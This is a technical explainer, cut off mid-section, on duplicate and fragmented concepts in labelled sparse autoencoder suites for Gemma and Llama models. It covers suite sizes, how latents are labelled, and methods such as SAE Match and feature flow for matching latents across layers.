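# Duplicate and fragmented concepts in labelled sparse autoencoder suites

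## What a labelled suite contains and how its latents are counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to break the model's internal activity into parts that people can read. It takes the vector of numbers that the model computes for a token (a word or word fragment) and rebuilds it from a few of the SAE's many thousands of units, which are called latents. Many latents fire on something recognisable, such as a single word, legal language or the end of a sentence. All the latents of one SAE form a dictionary.

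Since 2024 several groups have published suites, which are collections of dictionaries covering every layer of an open model, often with a smaller and a larger dictionary at the same point in the model. Another language model, the explainer, writes a short label for each latent, which produces a list with tens of millions of entries. The groups train most of these dictionaries separately, and the explainer labels each latent without seeing the others, so one concept can appear many times under nearly identical labels. The more often this happens, the worse the number of entries is as an estimate of the number of concepts in the model.

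### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many of the dictionaries read the residual stream, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes as a communication channel running through the whole model. The stream starts as the token's embedding, its initial vector. Each attention head (which moves information between tokens) and each MLP block (which processes one token at a time) reads the stream, computes something and adds its output back. Because components add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes remains in later layers unless a later component cancels it. An SAE at layer 8 and another at layer 12 may therefore both receive the same earlier contribution as part of their input.

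Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define the SAE by two functions, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector at one place, with $n$ entries. The encoder multiplies it by the matrix $W_{enc}$, adds the bias $b_{enc}$ and applies the activation function $\sigma$, which sets most of the results to zero. The result is $f(x)$, a list of $M$ numbers that gives the strength of each latent on this token. $M$ is the width of the dictionary and is much larger than $n$. The decoder multiplies $f(x)$ by the matrix $W_{dec}$ and adds the bias $b_{dec}$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The encoder determines when latent $i$ fires, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, written $d_i$, is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction.

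The suites differ in the choice of $\sigma$. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \odot H(z - \theta)$$

In this formula, $z$ is the encoder's result before activation, $\theta$ holds one positive threshold per latent, $H$ equals 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A latent keeps its value if it is above its threshold and is set to zero otherwise. TopK instead keeps the $K$ largest entries on each token and zeroes the rest. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained with TopK at $K = 50$, ranking each latent by its activation times the length of its decoder column. After training, they replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold that lets 50 latents through on average. Under TopK, a latent can be zeroed on a token just because 50 others rank higher, and the fixed threshold removes that dependence.

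Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to minimise a loss. For Gemma Scope it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of latents active on the token, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. The average of that number over many tokens is the dictionary's L0. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 7-gemmascope-res-131k* page lists a dictionary of 131,072 latents with an average L0 of 119, so fewer than one latent in a thousand fires on a typical token. TopK training needs no penalty because $K$ fixes the number of active latents, and He and colleagues minimise only the reconstruction error.

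Both losses depend on only one activation vector and one dictionary, so neither rewards finding something that a dictionary at another layer, or a wider one at the same layer, does not capture.

### What the three suites released

Gemma Scope came out in July 2024 and Llama Scope in October 2024. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended Gemma Scope to the Gemma 3 models, and Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-4b* page dates that release to December 2025. In the table, a site is a place within a layer. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input.

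| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers each of 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B | Llama-3.1-8B base | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruction-tuned |
| Layers | all 26 (2B) and all 42 (9B) | all 32 | all |
| Sites | attention output, MLP output, residual stream | the same, plus transcoders | the same, plus transcoders |
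| Widths at every layer | 2B: 16k and 65k; 9B: 16k and 131k | 32k and 131k | 16k and 262k |
| Other widths | up to about 1 million, residual stream, selected layers | none | up to about 1 million, residual stream, four layers per model |
| Sparsity | several L0 levels per dictionary | L0 of about 50 | two L0 targets at every layer, three at the four selected layers |

The widths are powers of two, so "16k" means 16,384 latents and "131k" means 131,072. Gemma Scope also includes one set of transcoders for the 2B model.

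Gemma Scope 2 changed the training as well as the models. McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the number of active latents (L0) and a chosen target, and they also penalise latents that fire too often. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also mentions a version of the Matryoshka loss, which is meant to reduce feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire on cases in which a more specific latent fires instead. The suite also includes some models trained on several layers at once.

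### Where the headline totals come from

The total number of latents in a suite is the product of its layers, sites and widths. The smallest useful slice of Gemma Scope, the set of 16k residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with one per layer, has more than 400,000 latents.

| What is in the count | Calculation | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream, 16k | 26 × 16,384 | 425,984 |
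| Gemma 2 2B, all sites and widths | 163 dictionaries | 10,485,760 |
| Gemma 2 9B, all sites and widths | 259 dictionaries | 22,609,920 |
| Both Gemma 2 models | 422 dictionaries | 33,095,680 |
| Llama Scope | 32 × 4 × (32,768 + 131,072) | 20,971,520 |

The Gemma rows include one sparsity level per dictionary and exclude the transcoders. They agree with the figures published by Lieberum and colleagues, who report more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million learned features, and note that many of the features likely overlap. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announcement repeats the total with the same caveat. Neither source presents the total as a count of distinct concepts or estimates the overlap.

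Llama Scope reports 256 SAEs in the whole release, or eight per layer, with two widths at each of four sites. Sixty-four of them are transcoders, and excluding these lowers the total from about 21 million latents to about 15.7 million.

These sums cover the same activations several times, most visibly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The residual stream there has seven dictionaries, one for each power of two from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. Together they hold 2,080,768 latents, and all seven reconstruct the same vectors.

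The headline count leaves out SAEs trained at other sparsity levels. With those included, Lieberum and colleagues released over 2,000 SAEs, or nearly five for each dictionary in the count above. If the extra versions are spread evenly over the widths, the files hold about 150 million latents. Gemma Scope 2 is larger still. At each layer, the attention, MLP and residual dictionaries have 3 × (16,384 + 262,144) = 835,584 latents at one sparsity level. The paper's list for the 27B model includes a layer 53, so that model has at least 54 layers (the numbering starts at zero) and at least 45 million latents of this kind. Its instruction-tuned version has as many again. McDougall and colleagues made that second set by fine-tuning the base model's dictionaries on chat data, so each latent in it began as a copy of one in the first.

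The totals include some latents that are of no use to a reader. He et al. consider a dictionary healthy when around 10% of its latents never fire in 100,000 tokens, a group that includes both very rare latents and failures of training. When they read through a sample of latents by hand, they could find no pattern in about 10%. Excluding latents in these proportions would reduce a total of 21 million without changing its order of magnitude, but excluding repeated latents could change it.

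### How latents get their labels

The labels are on Neuronpedia, a public website where each latent has its own page and users can search 50 million latents and other vectors by label text. Most of the Gemma Scope labels quoted below come from an OpenAI method documented on Neuronpedia's *oai token act pair* page. An explainer model, often GPT-4o mini, receives passages as lists of tokens with the latent's activation on each, and writes a phrase for what the active tokens have in common. A newer method, described on Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page, gives the explainer 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the most strongly activating token, and the ten output tokens whose scores the latent raises most. The latent's page shows the label, the explainer's name, the tokens the latent promotes and suppresses, and the share of tokens on which it fires.

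Labels cover nearly all of the two older suites, judging by one large retrieval. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked up 4,435 latents from an SAE set for GPT-2 Small, Gemma Scope's 2B dictionaries and Llama Scope, and found labels for all but one. They chose latents whose activity rises with how story-like a text is, so the sample was not random, but such latents seem unlikely to be better covered than others. At least part of Gemma Scope 2 is also labelled. Neuronpedia lists recent labels of widely varying quality for a 262k transcoder on the instruction-tuned 27B model. One label, "Browser developer tools", is usable, but another is only the letter "M", and a third contains a long stretch of the explainer's unfinished deliberation.

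A latent is a unit in the SAE's dictionary, and its direction is the vector $d_i$ that it writes. Its label is an explainer's guess, from a small sample of text, at what makes it fire. Its concept is whatever it represents in the model, if it represents any one thing. Lieberum and colleagues used the word "latent" for the SAE's units because earlier work had used "feature" for both those units and the model's own concepts.

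A single latent can have several labels. Latent 16 in the 16k dictionary at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B has three on Neuronpedia, each from a different explainer model: "references to specific individuals or characters in narratives", "that start with capitalized letters", and "names or identifiers". Counting labels would give three concepts for this one latent, or perhaps two. Different latents can also have nearly identical labels. Liu and colleagues found three Gemma latents labelled "punctuation marks and sentence endings", "end punctuation in sentences", and "punctuation and sentence-ending cues". One latent's activity most closely followed the prominence of characters in a text, another's the ordering of events, and the third's the building of a story world.

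### How one concept comes to repeat

The word "same" gives a small and fairly clean example. Four pages for dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B carry these labels, all by GPT-4o mini:

| Page | Version of the model | Layer | Width | Latent | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | base | 8 | 16k | 43 | instances of the word "same" in various contexts |
| Neuronpedia | base | 12 | 16k | 4609 | the repetition of the word "same" |
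| Neuronpedia | instruction-tuned | 9 | 131k | 43 | instances of the word "same" in various contexts |
| Neuronpedia | instruction-tuned | 20 | 131k | 14410 | instances of the word "same" or variations thereof |

Repetition across layers appears in two comparisons, between layers 8 and 12 of the base model and between layers 9 and 20 of the instruction-tuned model, each with width and model version held fixed. The residual stream readily explains this, because if the model marks the word "same" early on and leaves the mark in place, every dictionary at a later layer has to reconstruct it. McDougall and colleagues encountered this when they tried to assemble a multi-layer model from single-layer dictionaries and kept selecting latents at different layers for roughly the same concept.

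The table gives weaker evidence for repetition across widths. The latents at layers 8 and 9 have identical labels in a narrow and a wide dictionary, but the layer and the model version change along with the width. Both latents are also numbered 43, but each dictionary numbers its own latents, so the match is not evidence of a link. Such repeats are to be expected because two dictionaries at the same point in a model train on the same vectors, and representing whatever is common and important in those vectors lowers the reconstruction error of both.

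Even these labels do not show whether the latents represent the same thing. According to its Neuronpedia page, the layer 12 latent raises the scores of "same" in several capitalisations and of Dutch *dezelfde*, Swedish *samma* and Portuguese *mesmas*. It seems to represent the idea of sameness more than the English word. None of these words means "repetition", which the explainer seems to have added. A latent at layer 8 with nearly the same label might or might not have the same effect.

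A concept can also repeat inside a single dictionary. Llama Scope took a layer-15 latent that fires on historical events harmful to humanity and searched for the latents with the most similar decoder directions, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It kept six neighbours from the 32k dictionary, six from a dictionary of equal size trained with an older sparsity rule, and 24 from the 131k dictionary. GPT-4o described all 36 as concerning wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar events. The lowest similarity in the group was 0.28. For comparison, among as many random directions as a dictionary has latents, the closest pair reached only 0.09 at the 32k size and 0.10 at the 131k size. The latents are therefore related well beyond chance, but 0.28 is still far from 1, and the group contains local clusters for large-scale wars, climate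 change, pandemics and financial crises.

A duplicate latent represents the same concept as another latent, in the same dictionary or a different one. A fragment covers only some cases of a broader concept. Fragments arise through feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one, and through absorption. In principle, duplicates should fire on the same tokens, apart from differences in threshold, while fragments should divide the broader concept's tokens between them.

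The distinction between duplicates and fragments matters for counting because only duplicates can be removed without argument. If the latents for "same" at layers 8 and 12 do represent one thing, an inventory needs only one entry for them. The threats-to-humanity latents are harder to count. Someone who treats harm to humanity as a single concept will want to merge the dozens of latents that cover it, while someone who thinks pandemics and financial crises are different concepts will see little repetition. We can't tell from the loss or the labels which view is right.

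## Matching latents across layers by their weights

Labels cannot show whether the latents for "same" at layers 8 and 12 of Gemma 2 9B represent one concept. Another way to check is to compare their weights, which requires no text and no run of the language model. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) describes SAE Match, a method that compares whole dictionaries this way and gives every latent exactly one partner at another layer. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method from the same group that lets several latents share a partner.

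### Why a direction returns under a new number

If $x^{(t)}$ is the residual stream at layer $t$, and $a^{(t)}$ and $m^{(t)}$ are what the next attention and MLP blocks write, then

$$x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + a^{(t)} + m^{(t)}$$

Suppose an early layer represents a concept by adding a vector of length $c$ along a direction $v$, and the following blocks write nothing along $v$. The streams at layers $t$ and $t+1$ then both contain this vector. Under the Gemma Scope loss, a dictionary without a latent for $v$ has an extra squared error of about $c^2$ on every token where the vector is present. Adding the latent removes most of that error but adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for one more active latent. If $c^2$ is larger than $\lambda$ and the concept is common enough, training should produce a latent for $v$ at both layers. Two dictionaries trained independently can therefore learn nearly the same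 decoder column.

Training does not record which latents at different layers represent the same concept. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) point out in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* that this makes it hard to trace what happens to a latent in later layers.

Index numbers don't help match latents across layers. Swapping two latents in a dictionary, by moving their encoder rows, biases, thresholds and decoder columns together, leaves the reconstruction and the loss unchanged. Every ordering of the 16,384 latents is therefore equally good, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces. When Balagansky and colleagues compared latents with the same index in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B, they found large differences in all the weights.

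Two dictionaries can also differ when they are trained on the same layer. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. A latent may therefore lack a match at the next layer because the two SAEs happened to learn different features, even though the model still represents the concept there.

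### One partner for every latent

SAE Match treats the dictionary at layer $B$ as a shuffled and slightly altered copy of the one at layer $A$, and looks for the shuffle. Let $\pi$ be a permutation, which assigns each of the $M$ latents at layer $A$ its own latent at layer $B$. For the decoder columns $d_i$, the method chooses

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left\lVert d_i^{(A)} - d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)} \right\rVert_2^2$$

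Each term expands into the squared lengths of the two columns minus twice their dot product. Since $\pi$ uses every latent at layer $B$ exactly once, the squared lengths add up to the same total for every permutation. Only the dot products matter, and the problem becomes

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} d_i^{(A)} \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)}$$

For columns of length 1 the dot product is the cosine similarity, so the method finds the pairing with the highest total cosine.

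Matching 16,384 latents one-to-one is a linear assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. There are too many permutations to try them all, but standard solvers find the exact optimum from a table of the mismatch between every possible pair, which here has about 268 million entries. Because the solver minimises the total mismatch, it can assign a latent's closest partner to another latent that has worse alternatives.

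In their main experiments, Balagansky and colleagues sum the distances over encoder rows, decoder columns and biases. Matching by decoder columns alone would not distinguish two latents that write the same direction but fire on different text, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) identifies a latent by both its encoder and decoder weights. Between layers 19 and 20, however, matching by decoder alone worked about as well as matching by all three, while matching by encoder alone worked badly.

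A permutation assigns every latent a partner, even if it has no counterpart. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that, for pairs of SAEs in general, encoder-based and decoder-based assignments can agree on a partner even when the two latents are not very similar, since each assignment only picks the best available match. The result therefore has to include the distance between partners. Balagansky and colleagues found that close pairs more often had similar labels, and that distant pairs tended to be unrelated. The typical distance differs between pairs of layers, so it is hard to set a single cut-off for the whole model.

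### Folding the thresholds into the weights

The vectors in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B get longer with depth, and Balagansky and colleagues found that the JumpReLU thresholds rise along with them. The decoder columns all have similar lengths, so comparing them ignores the scale at which each latent works. To include it, they "fold" the threshold into the weights. For a latent with threshold $\theta_i$, they divide the encoder row and its bias by $\theta_i$, multiply the decoder column by $\theta_i$ and set the threshold to 1. The activation shrinks by the same factor as the column grows, so the SAE's output does not change:

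$$\frac{f_i(x)}{\theta_i} \cdot \theta_i d_i = f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The folded column $\theta_i d_i$ is the smallest contribution the latent can make when it fires. For decoder columns of length 1, the squared distance between two folded columns is

$$\lVert \theta_i d_i - \theta_j d_j \rVert_2^2 = \theta_i^2 + \theta_j^2 - 2\,\theta_i \theta_j \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Take a latent with threshold 2 and two candidates at the next layer, P and Q.

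| Candidate | Cosine | Threshold | Unfolded squared distance | Folded squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 3 | 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1 | 4 + 9 − 12 × 0.95 = 1.6 |
| Q | 0.85 | 2 | 2 − 2 × 0.85 = 0.3 | 4 + 4 − 8 × 0.85 = 1.2 |

Without folding, P is closer. With folding, Q is closer, because its scale fits better even though its direction fits worse.

This is the choice for one latent on its own. In the full assignment, the squared lengths cancel as before, so the result also depends on the other latents. For example, a second latent at the first layer might have threshold 3 and cosines of 0.90 with P and 0.85 with Q. Without folding, the squared distances total 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 if the first latent gets P and the second gets Q, and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 if they are swapped, so the first latent gets P. With folding, the totals are 1.6 + 2.8 = 4.4 and 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0, so the first latent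 gets Q.

Folding changes a decoder match only when thresholds vary within a dictionary. If all the latents in each dictionary shared one threshold, folding would multiply every dot product by the same number and leave the match unchanged, however much the threshold rose between layers.

The evidence on whether folding helps is mixed. In the 2024 experiments, folded matching produced more pairs with similar labels, and more pairs that fired together, than unfolded matching. Laptev and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 between layers 14 and 15 and found that folding had almost no effect on the solver's permutation unless the distance included the encoder bias. Folding mainly helped when they used a finished match to carry activations from one layer to the next, where the scale matters directly. The two results may be compatible, because folding with thresholds above 1 shrinks the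 encoder and bias terms and enlarges the decoder term, which is the one that gives good matches. That change in weighting could explain the benefit seen in 2024.

### Chains of matches

Given a permutation from layer $A$ to layer $B$ and another from $B$ to $C$, applying one after the other gives an approximate match from $A$ to $C$:

$$P^{(A \to C)} \approx P^{(B \to C)}\, P^{(A \to B)}$$

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so 25 permutations between neighbouring layers are enough to connect all 325 pairs of layers. Together they place each latent in a chain with one latent per layer. Errors build up along the chain because, after one wrong match, the remaining matches are for a different latent. If each step matched 90% of latents correctly, independently of the other steps, only 59% of chains would still be correct after five steps.

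### What SAE Match found on Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on the 16k residual-stream dictionaries that have labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini rated the labels of each pair of matched latents as "SAME", "MAYBE" or "DIFFERENT". Each experiment used about 1,600 such comparisons along 100 chains spanning 16 layers. The standard for "SAME" was fairly loose. One example in the instructions gives that rating to "words related to data labeling and classification" and "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format". These labels share a topic but could easily describe different latents. The test also depends on how reliable the labels are.

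Almost no pairs were rated "SAME" in the early layers, and the number began to rise after layer 10. The rate at which matched latents fired together followed a similar pattern but never fell to zero, so some early matches seem to be real even though the labels do not show it. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early latents may each respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to label.

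Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor matches in early layers mainly to uneven sparsity. The labelled dictionaries at layers 0 to 4 have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125. When 141 latents are active per token in one dictionary and 59 in the next, many latents in the first have no counterpart in the second. Replacing these dictionaries with others from Gemma Scope whose L0 varied less between layers let the matched latents reproduce the next layer's stream much better. Uneven sparsity probably doesn't explain the whole problem, because L0 stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, yet the label ratings remained poor up to about layer 10. The improvement was also in reconstruction, so it is unclear whether the early matches would have received better label ratings.

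The level of L0 matters as well as its evenness. In a test with five dictionaries of different sparsity at each of layers 20 and 21, the match reproduced the most variance at an L0 of about 70. With fewer active latents, the dictionaries left out too much of the stream. With more than about 100, more matches had to be right at once, and the wrong ones pushed the reconstruction in the wrong direction.

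To see how many layers a concept lasts, they matched latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 to those in every later layer and averaged the similarity ratings, which ran from 1 ("DIFFERENT") to 3 ("SAME"). The average fell gradually, and they describe the similarity as still significant after about five layers. Composed chains did nearly as well as direct matching over short distances, especially in later layers, but worse over longer ones. Because the average combines good and bad matches, it doesn't show how long any particular latent lasts. If a typical concept did last five layers, it would appear about five times in a set with one dictionary per layer.

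In the layer-skipping test, which does not use labels, Balagansky and colleagues encoded the stream at layer $t$, moved each activation to the matching latent at layer $t+1$, and decoded it with that layer's decoder. They then ran the rest of the model on the result instead of the true stream, using 100 passages each from web text, Wikipedia and code. From layer 10 onwards, the model's predictions got only slightly worse, with the smallest loss on web text. This is good evidence that many matched columns are nearly interchangeable, because a random permutation would have written the wrong directions into the stream.

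Success in skipping a layer is weaker evidence that the matching captures how the model develops concepts. The paper also tested skipping the layer without any matching, by decoding layer $t$ with its own decoder and using the result as the residual stream for layer $t+1$. SAE Match did only as well as this in the later layers, and worse in the early ones. Much of the success in skipping a layer may therefore come from how little the stream changes across one layer.

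The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B consists of the same reconstruction measurements and example chains for four latents from layer 10 to layer 28. It shows that the method runs on a second model, but it doesn't include a rate of label agreement to compare with Gemma's. Balagansky and colleagues published the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

### Feature flow: where a latent comes from

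The feature-flow method drops the permutation. Laptev and colleagues take a latent with decoder column $f$ (scaled to length 1) and pick the latent in another dictionary whose column has the highest cosine with it:

$$j = \arg\max_{k}\; f \cdot d_k^{(B)}$$

Nothing stops two latents from picking the same partner, so the match is many-to-one. The method normally works backwards. It starts from a latent in the residual stream at the end of a layer and looks for predecessors in three places: the residual stream before the layer, the output of the layer's MLP block and the output of its attention block. The best cosines in these places are $s^{(R)}$, $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$. Laptev and colleagues distinguish four origins:

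| Origin | $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$ | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | high | both low | the direction was already in the stream |
| Processed | high | at least one high | a block added to a direction already in the stream |
| Newborn | low | at least one high | a block in this layer wrote the direction |
| Unexplained | low | both low | no single predecessor accounts for the latent |

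The cut-off between high and low differs by layer. In a count of concepts, the carried-over latents are the obvious candidates for duplicates, and the newborn latents are candidates for new entries.

The comparison works only if all the dictionaries describe vectors in the same space. Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries for the 2B model do not meet this condition. They take as input a vector with 2,048 entries, from before the attention block's final transformation, while the residual stream has 2,304. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained their own attention SAEs.

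### How the origins change with depth

To check the cosines against the latents' activity, Laptev and colleagues took 250 texts from each of four datasets (web pages, children's stories, mathematics and Python code) and five random tokens from each text. For each latent active on those tokens, they recorded which of its three matched predecessors were also active. They then grouped the latents by the seven possible combinations of active predecessors, plus a "From nowhere" group where none was active.

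The cosines differed clearly between groups. For instance, latents with only an active MLP predecessor differed in $s^{(A)}$ from latents with active MLP and attention predecessors in every test across all layers and datasets. The decoder cosine therefore helps predict whether two latents fire together.

The mix of groups goes through three stages. In layers 0 to 5, the shares of latents from the previous residual stream and from nowhere change a lot before settling. The mix is fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, a growing share comes from the previous residual stream alone, and after layer 18 the share from the MLP alone declines. Later layers therefore seem to form fewer new latents and carry over more old ones, which is consistent with the better SAE Match results in the second half of the model.

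Across all layers, though, "From nowhere" was the largest group. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some of these latents fire sporadically and that others have the wrong match. A latent can also belong to different groups on different tokens. Latents that appeared with only an attention predecessor had a 45% chance of also appearing with both attention and residual predecessors. The shares therefore describe occasions when latents fire and don't measure what percentage of a dictionary is duplicates.

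In an appendix on Llama Scope, Laptev and colleagues report a similar division into three stages, at layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31, again with more carry-over towards the end. The groups were more equal in size than for Gemma, and latents with an active attention predecessor were much more common. They suspect that their own attention SAEs for Gemma were poorly trained. If so, the Llama figures would be the better guide to how much attention contributes. Cosine similarity separated the groups slightly less well on Llama Scope, possibly because its dictionaries were initially trained with TopK.

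### Removing a predecessor

If a latent depends on its matched predecessor, removing the predecessor should switch the latent off. Laptev and colleagues tested this on 13,106 active latents at layers 6, 12 and 18. They subtracted the predecessor's contribution (its activation times its decoder column) from the stream or from the block's output, then reran the model and checked whether the later latent still fired.

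Removing the predecessor with the highest cosine switched off the target much more often than removing one chosen at random from the top five, so the cosine ranking helps identify causes even among the closest candidates. When a target had several active predecessors, removing one had less effect, and switching the target off usually required removing them all. The method still missed some causes, because in many cases a target was as likely to keep firing after the removal, with no matched predecessor active, as to switch off.

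The test shows dependence, which is weaker than sameness. To a first approximation, subtracting a predecessor's column lowers the target's input by the dot product of that column and the target's encoder row. Kaneko and colleagues collect these products in a matrix,

$$M^{(t)} = W_{enc}^{(t+1)}\, W_{dec}^{(t)}$$

in which each entry measures how strongly a latent at one layer could feed a latent at the next. They note that the matrix ignores the biases and the selection of active latents, so it describes a potential link. A large entry could join two latents for the same concept, or it could join a latent for "Paris" to one for "France".

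### A chain for particle physics

The longest worked example in Laptev and colleagues' paper starts from latent 14548 at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B and follows its best matches through the residual stream. The chain has 26 latents, one for each layer. Some of their Neuronpedia labels are:

| Layer | Latent | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14403 | elements that indicate neglect or care in familial relationships |
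| 4 | 11935 | terms related to particle physics and their interactions |
| 6 | 2452 | key terms related to Dark Matter detection and experimental setups |
| 7 | 16335 | technical terminologies related to particle physics measurements |
| 11 | 7614 | terms related to particle physics and specifically the properties of W and Z bosons |
| 17 | 8130 | terms related to gauge bosons and their interactions within the context of particle physics |
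| 24 | 14548 | terms and references related to particle physics and standard model parameters |

Eighteen of the 26 labels contain the words "particle physics", so a list of labels with those words would include 18 entries from one chain, at one width and one site.

It is less clear whether the 18 latents are copies of one concept. The layer-7 latent has a cosine of only 0.3 with its layer-6 match, but 0.82 with a latent in the layer-7 MLP block labelled as concerning datasets and classification. The layer-17 latent has a cosine of 0.48 with its layer-16 match and 0.79 with an MLP latent for gauge theories. Laptev and colleagues call both the layer-7 and layer-17 latents "processed" and describe the chain as moving from measurement towards theory. In one of their steering experiments, they added latents' directions to the residual stream to push the output towards a topic, and cut chains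 wherever the residual cosine fell below 0.5. That rule would break this chain at layers 7 and 17, turning one long-lived concept into three.

A cosine of 0.3 is still well above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in this space would reach only about 0.08. As with the latents for threats to humanity, this shows that the latents are related, but not that they represent the same concept.

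Other chains drift further in meaning. One begins with official meetings and agreements and ends with weddings and marriage. Another passes from latents about fashion through a layer-12 latent labelled as mentions of London. In earlier steering experiments, adding a large amount of the London latent produced text about fashion shows, so the chain may reflect a real property of that latent's direction. But merging every latent on the chain into one inventory entry would treat London and fashion as the same concept.

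### When one latent becomes several

Chains have one latent per layer, so they cannot show a concept splitting into several. Suppose layer 10 has a single latent for financial crises, and layer 11 has one for bank failures and another for currency collapses. If the two layer 11 directions are perpendicular and the layer 10 direction lies halfway between them, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

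SAE Match must match the financial-crisis latent to only one of the two. The other must also be matched, because both dictionaries have the same number of latents and the permutation uses all of them, so it may be paired with an unrelated latent that was left over. One half of the concept then seems to continue across layers, while the other seems to come from the unrelated latent. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some latents do not match one-to-one and suggest more flexible methods for them.

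Running many-to-one matching backwards reveals the split, because it matches both layer-11 latents to the financial-crisis latent. Running it forwards would again find only one of the two, because it gives each earlier latent a single match. When two latents merge into one, forward matching finds both sources but backward matching finds only one. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) matches latents between different models by how their activations correlate, and its many-to-one matching has the same asymmetry. Each latent in the first model gets exactly one link, but a latent in the second can receive several.

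The cosine also falls as a concept splits into more latents. If the earlier direction is an equal mix of $k$ perpendicular later ones, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.5 for four and 0.33 for nine. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore discard all the links of a nine-way split. Real fragments of one concept probably share a component, which would keep the cosines higher, but a moderate cosine can still mean either a fragment or a merely related latent.

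Many-to-one matching did better than one-to-one matching in the comparisons that tested both. Laptev and colleagues used each method to predict the stream at layer 15 from the latents at layer 14, and matching by best decoder cosine explained more variance than any of the permutations. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) independently tested 100 matched pairs per setting. A language model described each latent from the text on which it fired and judged whether the two descriptions in each pair were similar. The table gives the share of pairs judged similar.

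| Dictionaries | Layers matched | SAE Match | Feature flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 55.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 11 | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 and 11 | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 13 | 17.2% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 25 | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0 and 25 | 8.0% | 8.4% |

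Between neighbouring layers of GPT-2, feature flow raises the share by about ten percentage points, a partial improvement. Over longer distances, both methods do badly, with similar results. Composing matches layer by layer on GPT-2 lowered the share further, to 6.8% for SAE Match and 7.8% for feature flow between layers 5 and 11. Both methods build long chains from these short steps, so their long chains may be unreliable.

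The low Gemma figures come from MLP outputs, so they don't apply to the residual stream. An MLP block's output contains only what that block has just written, so no signal persists from earlier layers for the next dictionary to relearn. Even so, decoder cosines seem to have missed some matches. Cao and colleagues also matched the same dictionaries with their own method, which compares the model's internal states on the tokens where each latent fires most strongly. A judge rated 58.6% of its pairs between layers 12 and 13 as similar. The judge's descriptions came from the same kind of evidence, which favours their method, but the gap between the two methods is large and fits their objection that a decoder column leaves out the contexts in which a latent fires.

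## Matching latents by when they fire and what they cause

To compare latents by when they fire, researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record how strongly each latent in both dictionaries activates on each token. To compare what latents cause, they can remove a latent while the model runs and see what changes.

### Correlation and overlap

Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the activations of two latents on token $t$, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be their averages over the sample. Their Pearson correlation is

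$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_t - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar b)^2}}$$
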